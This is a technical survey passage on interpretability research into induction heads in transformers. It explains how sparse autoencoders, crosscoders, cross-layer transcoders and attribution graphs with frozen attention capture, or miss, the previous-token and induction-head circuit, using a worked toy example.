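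Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, repeated the test on a model of the same design with a stricter measure. They evaluated every token rather than a selected subset, and averaged the absolute change in loss so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel deterioration on others. The simple story explained 28.2%. Adding the same tokens through the other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%, although that version also excluded everything before the previous token from the keys. The figure for the keys rose only from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggests that earlier tokens contribute.

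### Diffusion models and compressed attention

All these models predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion models start with hidden tokens and fill them in using the context on both sides. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small attention-only models of both kinds with one, two and three layers. One-layer models of either kind showed almost no induction, while deeper ones acquired it abruptly.

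In the diffusion models, the circuit has two pathways. One first-layer head records the token to the left of each position, and another records the token to the right. Induction heads in the second layer use these records to find places elsewhere in the text with the same neighboring tokens. Catruna and Radoi measured induction as the gain in log-probability for the correct token when the text repeats. They ablated one head at a time and let later heads recompute their attention, so the experiment tests the link between the layers.

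| Layers | Run | Induction score (nats) | Drop without the previous-token head | Drop without the next-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 3.59 | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| 2 | B | 3.54 | 2.07 | 1.62 |
| 2 | C | 3.88 | 2.47 | 1.88 |
| 3 | A | 4.73 | 3.02 | 3.30 |
| 3 | B | 4.67 | 3.30 | 2.57 |
| 3 | C | 4.51 | 3.00 | 2.16 |

(The scores are for copying from earlier text. Copying from later text worked about equally well.)

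The previous-token head accounts for more than half of the score in every run. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbour supported one answer and the right neighbour supported another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Ablating the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer that the right neighbour supported, and ablating the next-token head shifted it the other way. General damage to the model wouldn't produce opposite shifts, so the shifts are better evidence for the two pathways than the size of the drops.

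Unlike in the left-to-right case, the query has to come from the first-layer heads too, because a hidden position contains only a mask token, whose embedding is the same everywhere. The largest term in the expansion of the attention score therefore has an earlier head on both the query and key sides, which combines Q- and K-composition. It contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and no other term reached 2.4.

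The rule was also less uniform than in the worked example. When Catruna and Radoi checked one induction head against the whole vocabulary, the token it copied received the highest logit for only about one in five source tokens. They removed the normalisation layers from small models and tested them on random tokens, so their results don't show whether larger diffusion models use the same circuit on natural text.

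In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) looked for the circuit in a 24-layer model with multi-head latent attention. In this design, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory, all heads in a layer compute their values and most of their keys from one shared, compressed vector. The five induction heads they detected were all in layer 12. The heads that attended most consistently to the previous token were in layers 2, 3 and 10, so their output could reach the induction heads.

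The two-head mechanism requires that order, but S and colleagues didn't test whether the induction heads depend on the earlier ones. The study shows that the expected attention patterns can occur in this architecture, but not how the heads work together. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient to gather induction heads in one layer, and acknowledge that they trained only one model, with no standard-attention model for comparison. The induction scores were also low, between 0.19 and 0.25, and were measured on simple stories instead of random tokens.

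### How much carries over to large models

Experiments on larger models have mostly tested the induction heads themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the evidence in larger models as primarily behavioural. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it evidently had some other way to do part of the task. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage was specific to induction heads.

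Comparing the effects of ablating heads and MLP layers is also useful. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Ablating the strongest of these heads reduced in-context copying more than ablating random heads did, but ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by about as much or more. In Pythia-70m, the reductions were 1.41 for the head and 2.16 for the MLP. An MLP layer does many other things, so this result doesn't show that it is part of the induction circuit.

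*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the earlier half of the circuit in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each model had eight or nine heads that attended strongly to the previous token. Ablating all of these heads cut accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero in Pythia and from 1% to zero in OLMo, while ablating random heads did not lower it. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but ablating random heads also lowered it to 1.3%. The result is consistent with several heads sharing the previous-token role, but it is weak evidence that induction depends on them, since accuracy was below 5% in all three models before ablation.

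Large models also match more than identical tokens. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that meets the definition of an induction head on random text and also helps to translate between English, French and German. Another such head matched phrases of the same type. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues couldn't reverse engineer these heads. They also report evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 match positions through Q-composition, so a head that passes the behavioural test may not use K-composition.

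In small attention-only models, the link from a previous-token head to an induction head's keys is well enough established to serve as a known answer, although it is still an idealisation to say that one early head supplies everything or that only one token has to match. It is also well established that large models contain heads that behave like induction heads, but a single previous-token head and an exact match between tokens are both idealisations there. A method that finds the previous-token signal spread over many heads may therefore be describing a large model correctly, but the same result on the D A B C A model would be a mistake.

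## Sparse dictionaries of activations and the "previous token" feature

The only link between the two heads is the record of A that head 1 adds to the vector at B's position. Sparse autoencoders split such vectors into parts, so they are a natural way to look for this record. They find it in both small and large models, but they reveal much less about why either head attends where it does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

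A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

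ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most activations to zero. Training could lower this penalty without making the activations sparser by shrinking them and lengthening the directions, so we fix the length of every direction at 1. Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations at each position.

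The error term, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the features miss. Adding it back makes the decomposition exact, but the term has no known interpretation.

One can train an autoencoder on the residual stream or on the output of an attention or MLP layer. Ge, Zhu and colleagues train one for every component of GPT-2 that writes to the residual stream. The stream at any point is then the sum of features from the autoencoders of earlier components, their error terms and a vector for the position.

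### A dictionary for D A B C A

After head 1 runs, the vector at B has a 1 for B in its current slot and a 1 for A in its previous slot. An ideal dictionary for the stream at this point has eight features, four for the current token and four for the previous one. Two are active at each position, and together they reconstruct the vector exactly. The feature "the previous token was A" is active only at position 3, where head 1 wrote it.

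The number of features depends on where we put the dictionary and on the size of the vocabulary:

| Activations | Features | With 4 tokens | With 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, before head 1 | "the current token is A" | 4 | 50,000 |
| Output of head 1 | "the previous token was A" | 4 | 50,000 |
| Residual stream between the heads | both of these kinds | 8 | 100,000 |
| Output of head 2 | "B is next by induction" | 4 | 50,000 |

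Representing the whole circuit therefore takes 12 features for four tokens and 150,000 for a realistic vocabulary. The weights apply one rule to every token, but the dictionary has features only for the rule's results on individual tokens.

The dictionary also has no entry for the match. Suppose we change head 2 so that a query of A matches a record of B, or change the 8 to −8. The model makes different predictions, but the vectors between the heads are the same as before, and so is any dictionary trained on them. With a dictionary for head 2's output, we could see that a different token is being copied, but not which comparison led to it. Likewise, head 1's records would look the same whether it finds the previous position with sine waves or with the quadratic rule from *The Transformer Cookbook*.

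Defenders of dictionaries can reply that we should combine the features with the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates how each feature changes a head's queries and keys. In the example, "the previous token was A" would change head 2's keys but not its queries, which identifies it as a feature that helps direct attention. A description based only on the tokens that a feature responds to or promotes would miss this. But the match depends on a query and a key together, so we would still need to multiply query-side features with key-side features, as Kamath and colleagues do.

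### "Previous token" features in trained models

Ge, Zhu and colleagues found features that record the previous token in GPT-2 small, using a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. The model splits this word into "Web" and "M". At the first "M", features that mean "the previous token was Web" are active, and they come mainly from a head in layer 2 that appears to be a previous-token head. An induction head in layer 5 attends from the second "Web" to the first "M" and copies "M" to the second "Web", where a feature that promotes single capital letters becomes active. One "M" feature supplies 35% of that activation, and seven related features supply another 33%.

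They also traced the layer-2 head's attention to the previous position to a group of features from the first attention layer that collect position information. This approach works in GPT-2 because the model adds a position vector to the residual stream. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, and in those with rotary attention, positions affect the attention score without passing through the residual stream, so even a perfect dictionary of the stream might not explain why the head attends one position back.

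In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally" in the first "Aunt Sally". Nearly all the strong connections from "Aunt" to this feature ran through the same set of heads. When they changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found features for "token after 'Mary'". A large commercial model therefore contains the same kind of record that head 1 writes in the toy model, but several heads write it instead of one.

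Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed such features through training in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained one dictionary on activations from 32 stages in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. Features for the previous token arose at around 1,000 to 5,000 training steps. Most induction features, which are active at the second A and help to predict B, arose between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. That order fits a mechanism in which induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but it could also arise because many things become more complex during training. The study covers only one layer in the middle of the model and did not test whether the later features need the earlier ones.

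"Previous token" features are easy to overlook. Jakob Hansen reports a large group of them in top-k autoencoders for GPT-2 small and says that automatically generated descriptions mostly misinterpret them. Presumably, this is because the tokens on which such a feature is active have little in common except the token before them. The features formed a group in a graph he built from their directions. Hansen suggests that a single head might write or read them all, or that part of the residual stream might be reserved for them, but he hadn't checked.

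### Assigning induction features to heads

The first detailed study of dictionaries for attention outputs was more informative about the second head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on several models, including a two-layer model with MLP layers and all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. They placed each autoencoder just before the output matrix $W_O$, where the results of the layer's heads still sit side by side in one long vector. A feature's direction $d$ then consists of one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much of the feature belongs to that head:

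$$\text{share of head } k = \frac{\lVert d_k \rVert}{\sum_{k'} \lVert d_{k'} \rVert}$$

This calculation uses only the autoencoder's weights, but a second one uses activations. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a linear function of the long vector, so it is a sum of one term per head plus a constant. With the attention patterns also frozen, it becomes a sum over the positions from which the heads copied.

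The study's main example is a feature in the two-layer model that means "board is next by induction". It is active at the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and then "black" again. It isn't active when the model predicts "board" for another reason, such as after "ran her fingernails on a chalk". One induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. When the activation exceeds a threshold, earlier "board" tokens account for over 99.9% of it. Removing the feature increases the model's loss, and 82% of the total increase comes from cases where "board" is the correct next token.

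This is good evidence about what the induction head copies and how that affects the prediction. But freezing the attention patterns hides the previous-token head's contribution. In the D A B C A model, this method would attribute the feature "B is next by induction" entirely to the B that head 2 copies, and none of it to the record of A. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves much of the QK circuits unexplained.

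The features can still suggest what a head is matching. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small. For one head in layer 4, all ten were consistent with a previous-token head. In layer 5, the features suggested that one induction head needs a match of at least two tokens and that another needs only one.

The dictionary suggested this difference between the two heads, and they confirmed it with experiments that didn't use a dictionary. On random repeated tokens, the first head's attention to the correct position rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the matching stretch grew longer, while the second head already reached 0.7 with a short match. On real text, they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one. The first head's average attention to the correct position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but the second head's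 remained at 0.43.

### One feature per token

The "board" feature was one of hundreds like it. In the same two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues selected every feature for which the induction head had a share of at least 0.6, which gave 586 candidates, about 5% of all the features that were ever active. For each candidate, they took the token it promoted most and checked whether the feature became active where that token was due to repeat. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head. They describe the test as crude and likely to produce many false positives and false negatives.

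Even if each of the 450 features promoted a different token, they would cover less than 1% of a vocabulary of 50,000. The dictionary had room for only 16,384 features in total. Kissane and colleagues worry that larger models may need extremely wide dictionaries if those models have many families with one feature per token. They suggest that missing features may show up as combinations of learned ones.

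A head with value vectors of length 64 also has to fit its 50,000 records into 64 dimensions. The geometric bound from Liu, Liu and Gore implies that the largest overlap between any two records is at least about 0.125. A dictionary may therefore fail to separate some records because the head itself hardly separates them.

Single-token features also make up much of other dictionaries. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 76% of the features in one dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 respond to a token on its own. The autoencoders it proposes are built on the assumption that a residual vector resembles the one its current token would produce alone. This could remove the need for many current-token features, but the features that record the previous token would remain, because the same B can follow many different tokens.

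A more promising reply is that the features in such a family are related to each other in a simple way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a layer that adds information about the previous token to each position:

$$t'_i = t_i + A\, t_{i-1}$$

If the original vectors are built from $m$ features $v_1, \dots, v_m$, a dictionary trained on the new vectors will probably find $2m$ features, the originals and their "echoes" $A v_1, \dots, A v_m$. Each echo represents the same concept as its original, but one position later.

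Head 1 in the D A B C A model does this, with $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ as the matrix $A$. Multiplying the direction for "the current token is A" by $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ gives the direction for "the previous token was A", and the same matrix works for B, C and D. Wattenberg and Viégas note that knowing the matrix would help organise the catalogue of features. In the example, it would reduce four apparently separate features to one rule. But a dictionary doesn't supply the matrix, so we have to take it from the weights or infer it from pairs of features that someone has already matched. Wattenberg and Viégas also leave open how far real networks resemble their idealised case.

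*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes a head's output features with rules about its input features, which makes it easier to understand how each feature is computed. For a copying head, though, a rule such as "if B is in the right place, promote B" still applies to only one token, and someone has to notice that the same rule recurs across the vocabulary.

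### Crosscoders merge layers, not positions

Ordinary dictionaries repeat features across layers as well as across tokens. In GPT-2, the head in layer 2 writes the "Web" record and the induction head in layer 5 reads it, so separate dictionaries for the residual stream after layers 2, 3 and 4 would each need a copy of the feature for that record. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Lerner, Balcells and colleagues) finds that a considerable number of features pass from one layer to the next.

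Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders to deal with this repetition. A crosscoder has one set of feature activations for several layers. If $a^l_j$ is the activation at layer $l$ and position $j$, then

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_E^l\, a^l_j + b_E\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l_j = W_D^l f_j + b_D^l$$

Each feature has a separate direction in every layer, and the sparsity penalty multiplies its activation by the sum of their lengths. The direction may change from layer to layer, so what makes it one feature is that it is active on the same tokens throughout. (Ge, Shu and colleagues used the same method for Pythia, with stages of training in place of layers.)

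Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which separate dictionaries need 13 features and a crosscoder needs three. For the sequence D A B C A, separate dictionaries have 12 features, 4 before head 1 and 8 after it. A crosscoder needs only eight, because each "current token" feature covers both points. In preliminary experiments on an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder took about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach a given loss.

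The crosscoder can't also merge "the current token is A" with "the previous token was A", because the first is active at position 2 and the second at position 3, while every term in the crosscoder's equations refers to the same position $j$. Head 1 performs the step from position 2 to position 3.

The difficulty is clearest in a strictly causal crosscoder, where each feature reads one layer and predicts the outputs of later ones. Before head 1 runs, the vector at position 3 contains only B, so a feature that reads it has no information about the A that came before. If all four tokens are equally likely to precede B, the best prediction for the previous slot is 0.25 in every coordinate, which leaves 75% of the record's squared length unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues state that crosscoders of this type can't capture the computation of attention layers. The remedies they were considering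 included taking the attention patterns as given and developing sparse replacements for attention layers. A crosscoder that reads all layers at once can reconstruct the record, but only by reading it after head 1 has written it.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes Temporal SAEs, which link neighbouring positions through a training process that encourages a designated group of features to have similar activations on adjacent tokens. They still reconstruct the vector at each position separately. Encouraging similarity also doesn't suit the induction circuit, because the record of the previous token usually changes from one position to the next.

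### Feature splitting and reconstruction error

The penalty favours a different dictionary from the eight features we have assumed training would find. At B, two features with an activation of 1 each incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "B preceded by A", whose direction lies halfway between the two, can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. A dictionary with room for all 16 pairs of tokens can therefore achieve a lower penalty with one feature per pair. The feature for "the previous token was A" is then split into four, one for each current token.

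Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides what looks like one feature into several narrower ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible token pairs, too many for any dictionary to give each its own feature, but common pairs could still get one. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a likely example of splitting. One feature responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and another to the comma after "One day". Their cosine similarity is 0.999, where 1 would mean the same direction. They are an extreme case, since they top a list of the 20 feature pairs that interact most strongly. For the induction circuit, splitting means that a record of the previous token can be present in the model even if no feature corresponds to it alone.

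Ge, Shu and colleagues argue that splitting wastes room in the dictionary, and they observed it only rarely, among highly active features. However, they were asking whether a concept shared by several stages of training would get more than one feature, not whether a record splits according to the token that follows it. In the latter case, the narrower features are active on different text and reduce the penalty. The training objective of a top-k autoencoder with $k = 2$ doesn't favor pairs in the example, since both dictionaries reconstruct every vector perfectly.

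The penalty also makes activations too small. For a feature whose true strength is 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of $1 - \lambda/2$, or 0.8 if $\lambda = 0.4$. Suppose we replace the vector at B with a reconstruction from the eight-feature dictionary, with both active features at 0.8. The error is only 4% of the vector's squared length, but head 2's score for B falls from 8 to 6.4. Among five tokens, the attention on B is still 0.993. In a text of 2,048 tokens with one match, it falls from 0.59 to 0.23. A small reconstruction error can therefore change attention a lot when there are many other positions.

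Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of whole layers in GPT-2 with their reconstructions and tested the model on sentences like the "John and Mary" example. Performance stayed about the same when they replaced the layers that contain the previous-token and induction heads, but not when they replaced layer 0 or the later layers. They also measured the general quality of the reconstructions by the share of the loss recovered compared with setting the output to zero. This share was 87% for the induction layer of the two-layer model and between 76% and 99% for the layers of GPT-2. They caution that zero may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate these figures.

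Errors matter more when one follows a computation through many layers. Kamath and colleagues found that with dictionaries on the output of every attention layer, the error accumulated until error terms dominated their explanations. They placed their dictionaries on the residual stream instead, which reduced the error but made the features' effects through MLP layers nonlinear.

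## Attribution graphs with attention held fixed

A sparse dictionary lists the features active at each position but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) add these connections. For a single prompt, they draw a graph that runs from the tokens through the active features to the predicted next token, with a number on every edge. To make the numbers exact, they hold the attention patterns fixed, which removes K-composition from the graph.

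### Cross-layer transcoders

If an MLP layer lies between two features, the effect of one on the other depends on the rest of the layer's input. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the layer. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

A cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for every layer, and each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of all later ones. If $x^{\ell}_i$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads at position $i$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}_i$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}_i$ are

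$$a^{\ell}_i = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_E^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}_i\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}_i = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_D^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}_i$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and an error of 11.5%.

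Cross-layer transcoder features span layers because models often amplify the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced this path to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but can hide real steps. For example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the single-layer graph, but this interaction was missing from the cross-layer graph.

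### The replacement model and its error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs and letting the attention layers run as usual. Small errors in its early layers compound in later ones. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which were chosen because the original completed them correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

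A local replacement model is specific to one prompt. At each layer and position, it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed on that prompt. All its activations and logits then match the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

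Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones and no known meaning. Ameisen and colleagues tried their method on a prompt where the model refused a scrambled request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

### Computing and pruning the edges

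With attention frozen, information can travel between MLP layers in only two ways, and both are linear. The residual stream carries a vector forward unchanged, and a head $h$ moves it from position $j$ to position $i$ by multiplying it by $A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV}$, where $A^h_{ij}$ is now a constant. A path is a sequence of such steps, and its effect is the product of their matrices. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

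$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\; d_s^{\,\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. $J_\ell$ is the sum of the matrix products for all paths from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. For an edge that starts at a token, the token's embedding replaces the source feature's activation and directions. For an edge that ends at the output, the logit's direction replaces $e_t$.

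A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the JumpReLU, so the graph breaks that input down exactly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges. The older approach of ablating features one at a time needs a separate model run for each feature.

If the attention patterns could vary, an edge would have no single value. A feature's effect through a key would depend on the query and, because of the softmax, on all the other positions. The graphs freeze the patterns, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, so they include the OV circuits and leave out the QK circuits.

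An edge also combines the contributions of all the heads that carried the information. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With twelve heads per layer and five attention layers in between, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ sequences of steps, before counting the positions they could pass through. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this problem by training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the original and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Knowing which heads carried an edge still doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

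A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the incoming edges of each node to sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The influence of a node is the total strength of its paths to the output logits, weighted by the probability of each output. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total, and then the strongest edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

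### The graph for D A B C A

The D A B C A model has no MLP layers, so a transcoder has nothing to replace and there are no error nodes. The graph consists of five tokens and four output logits. Anything missing from it is therefore due to frozen attention, not poor features.

The edge from the token B to the logit of B has a weight of 0.9987. The residual stream carries B's embedding past head 1, and head 2 then moves it to the last position with an attention weight of 0.9987.

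Two paths lead from the first A to the last position. In the first, head 2 moves A's embedding there directly with a weight of 0.0003, but this raises the logit of A, not B. In the second, head 1 copies A into the previous slot at B's position. Head 2 attends to that position with a weight of 0.9987 but copies only its current slot, so the copy of A doesn't reach the output. The edge from the first A to the logit of B is therefore exactly zero.

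We can see what freezing removes by differentiating. Let $r$ be the strength of the record at B's position, which is 1 in the example, and $d$ its direction. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ after head 1, and $u_B$ is the direction that the logit $y_B$ reads, then

$$\frac{\partial y_B}{\partial r} \;=\; A^{(2)}_{53}\; u_B^{\top} W_{OV}^{(2)}\, d \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial A^{(2)}_{5j}}{\partial r}\; u_B^{\top} W_{OV}^{(2)}\, x_j$$

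The first term measures how much of the record head 2 moves to the output, which is zero here. The second measures the record's effect on where head 2 attends. When the attention weights are constants, their derivatives are zero, so the second term vanishes however large it was. In any model with attention held fixed, an edge can't include an effect that acts only through a head's queries or keys.

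The table compares the logits when we remove the first A by setting its embedding to zero:

| | D | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.9987 | 0.0003 |
| First A removed, attention frozen | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.9987 | 0.0003 |
| First A removed, attention recomputed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With frozen attention, the model still predicts B even when no A comes before the B in the prompt. Without freezing, the attention on B falls from 0.9987 to 0.2 and the four tokens tie. A head that always attends two positions back would also attend from the last A to B, and its graph would be almost identical. Readers therefore can't tell from this prompt's graph whether the head is doing induction or attending a fixed distance back.

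Letting the patterns vary when we take the derivative would not fix this. The second term in the formula would then be $8 \times 0.9987 \times 0.0013 \approx 0.01$, but removing the record lowers the logit of B by 0.80. The softmax is close to its maximum, so only a large change in the score has much effect.

### Why pruning can discard the record

The graph above has no node for the record because head 1 writes it and transcoders have features only for MLP layers. The record would have a node if head 1 wrote it into a third slot and an MLP layer between the heads copied it from there into the previous slot. The model's predictions would stay the same. A perfect transcoder for this MLP would have a feature for "the previous token was A", active at B's position.

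An edge of weight 1 runs from the first A to this feature, because head 1 moves A there through its OV circuit. But the feature has no outgoing edges, since it affects the output only through head 2's keys. Its influence is therefore zero, so pruning removes it at any threshold below 100%. The pruned graph attributes the prediction of B entirely to the earlier B.

In a trained model, such a feature can remain in a pruned graph if it also affects the output by another route, such as a later head copying part of it. The "last token was Aunt" features that Kamath and colleagues found did appear in a pruned graph. With attention frozen, though, the feature's outgoing edges measure only those other routes, not its effect on keys.

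The usual quality checks don't detect the omission. The replacement score, for example, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. On one prompt, the 18-layer model scored 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones. The graph for D A B C A scores a perfect 1, even though it leaves out why the model predicts B.

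Ameisen and colleagues also check their graphs by changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs describe real interactions. But they also keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments, as Olsson and colleagues do in their pattern-preserving ablations. Ablating "the previous token was A" therefore leaves the logit of B unchanged, as the graph predicts, so the test can reveal a bad transcoder but not a missing link through the keys.

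### Two meanings of "cross-layer"

Unlike K-composition, which links layers across positions, a cross-layer transcoder spans layers at one position. Every term in its equations has the same position, as with crosscoders, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the method for a single token position. For example, a layer 1 feature that is active at position 3 can contribute to layer 5's MLP output at position 3, but not at position 5.

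The induction circuit moves information between positions only in the attention layers, which the transcoder doesn't replace. A larger or more accurate transcoder would reduce the errors in the MLP layers but still couldn't explain why head 2 attends to B.

### Where the graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues call this problem "missing attention circuits", and induction is their first example. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph connects "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". They concede that the method might be considered a regression, because earlier work had explained this mechanism.

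Their second example is a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They investigated manually and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

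Omissions like this can also occur in otherwise informative graphs. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly because it changes where heads attend.

They report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is hard to quantify, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method can also fail because error nodes hide important steps or because a graph is too complex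 to summarise. It can also miss features that matter because something has kept them inactive, since the graph leaves out inactive features by default.

Freezing attention may also affect broader conclusions about the model. Lindsey and colleagues observe that pruned graphs often have nodes in all layers at the last position but only in early layers at previous positions. They suggest that the model retrieves information from earlier tokens in the early layers and does much of the remaining computation at the last position. That may be right, but pruning would also remove any late-layer feature at an earlier position that acts only through keys, so the method itself could produce some of this pattern.

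### The case for freezing

Holding attention fixed loses little when the step being studied happens after the heads have moved the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph revealed a step that was not obvious from the text, since "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

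Hanna and colleagues reproduced this result in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, which changed the most likely answer from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, also replicated and extended the method.

In another example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that the model has not yet produced. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an", because the next word will be "accountant". In the largest model they traced, which has 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" at the last position activated features that promote "an".

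Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at producing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved its performance on "an", while multiplying random features by five did not help. The graph doesn't explain the attention patterns, but it can still show the key step because that step links features at one position. Hanna and Ameisen say that edges that ignore effects on attention are often useful in practice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes attention to trace circuits in models that process images and text.

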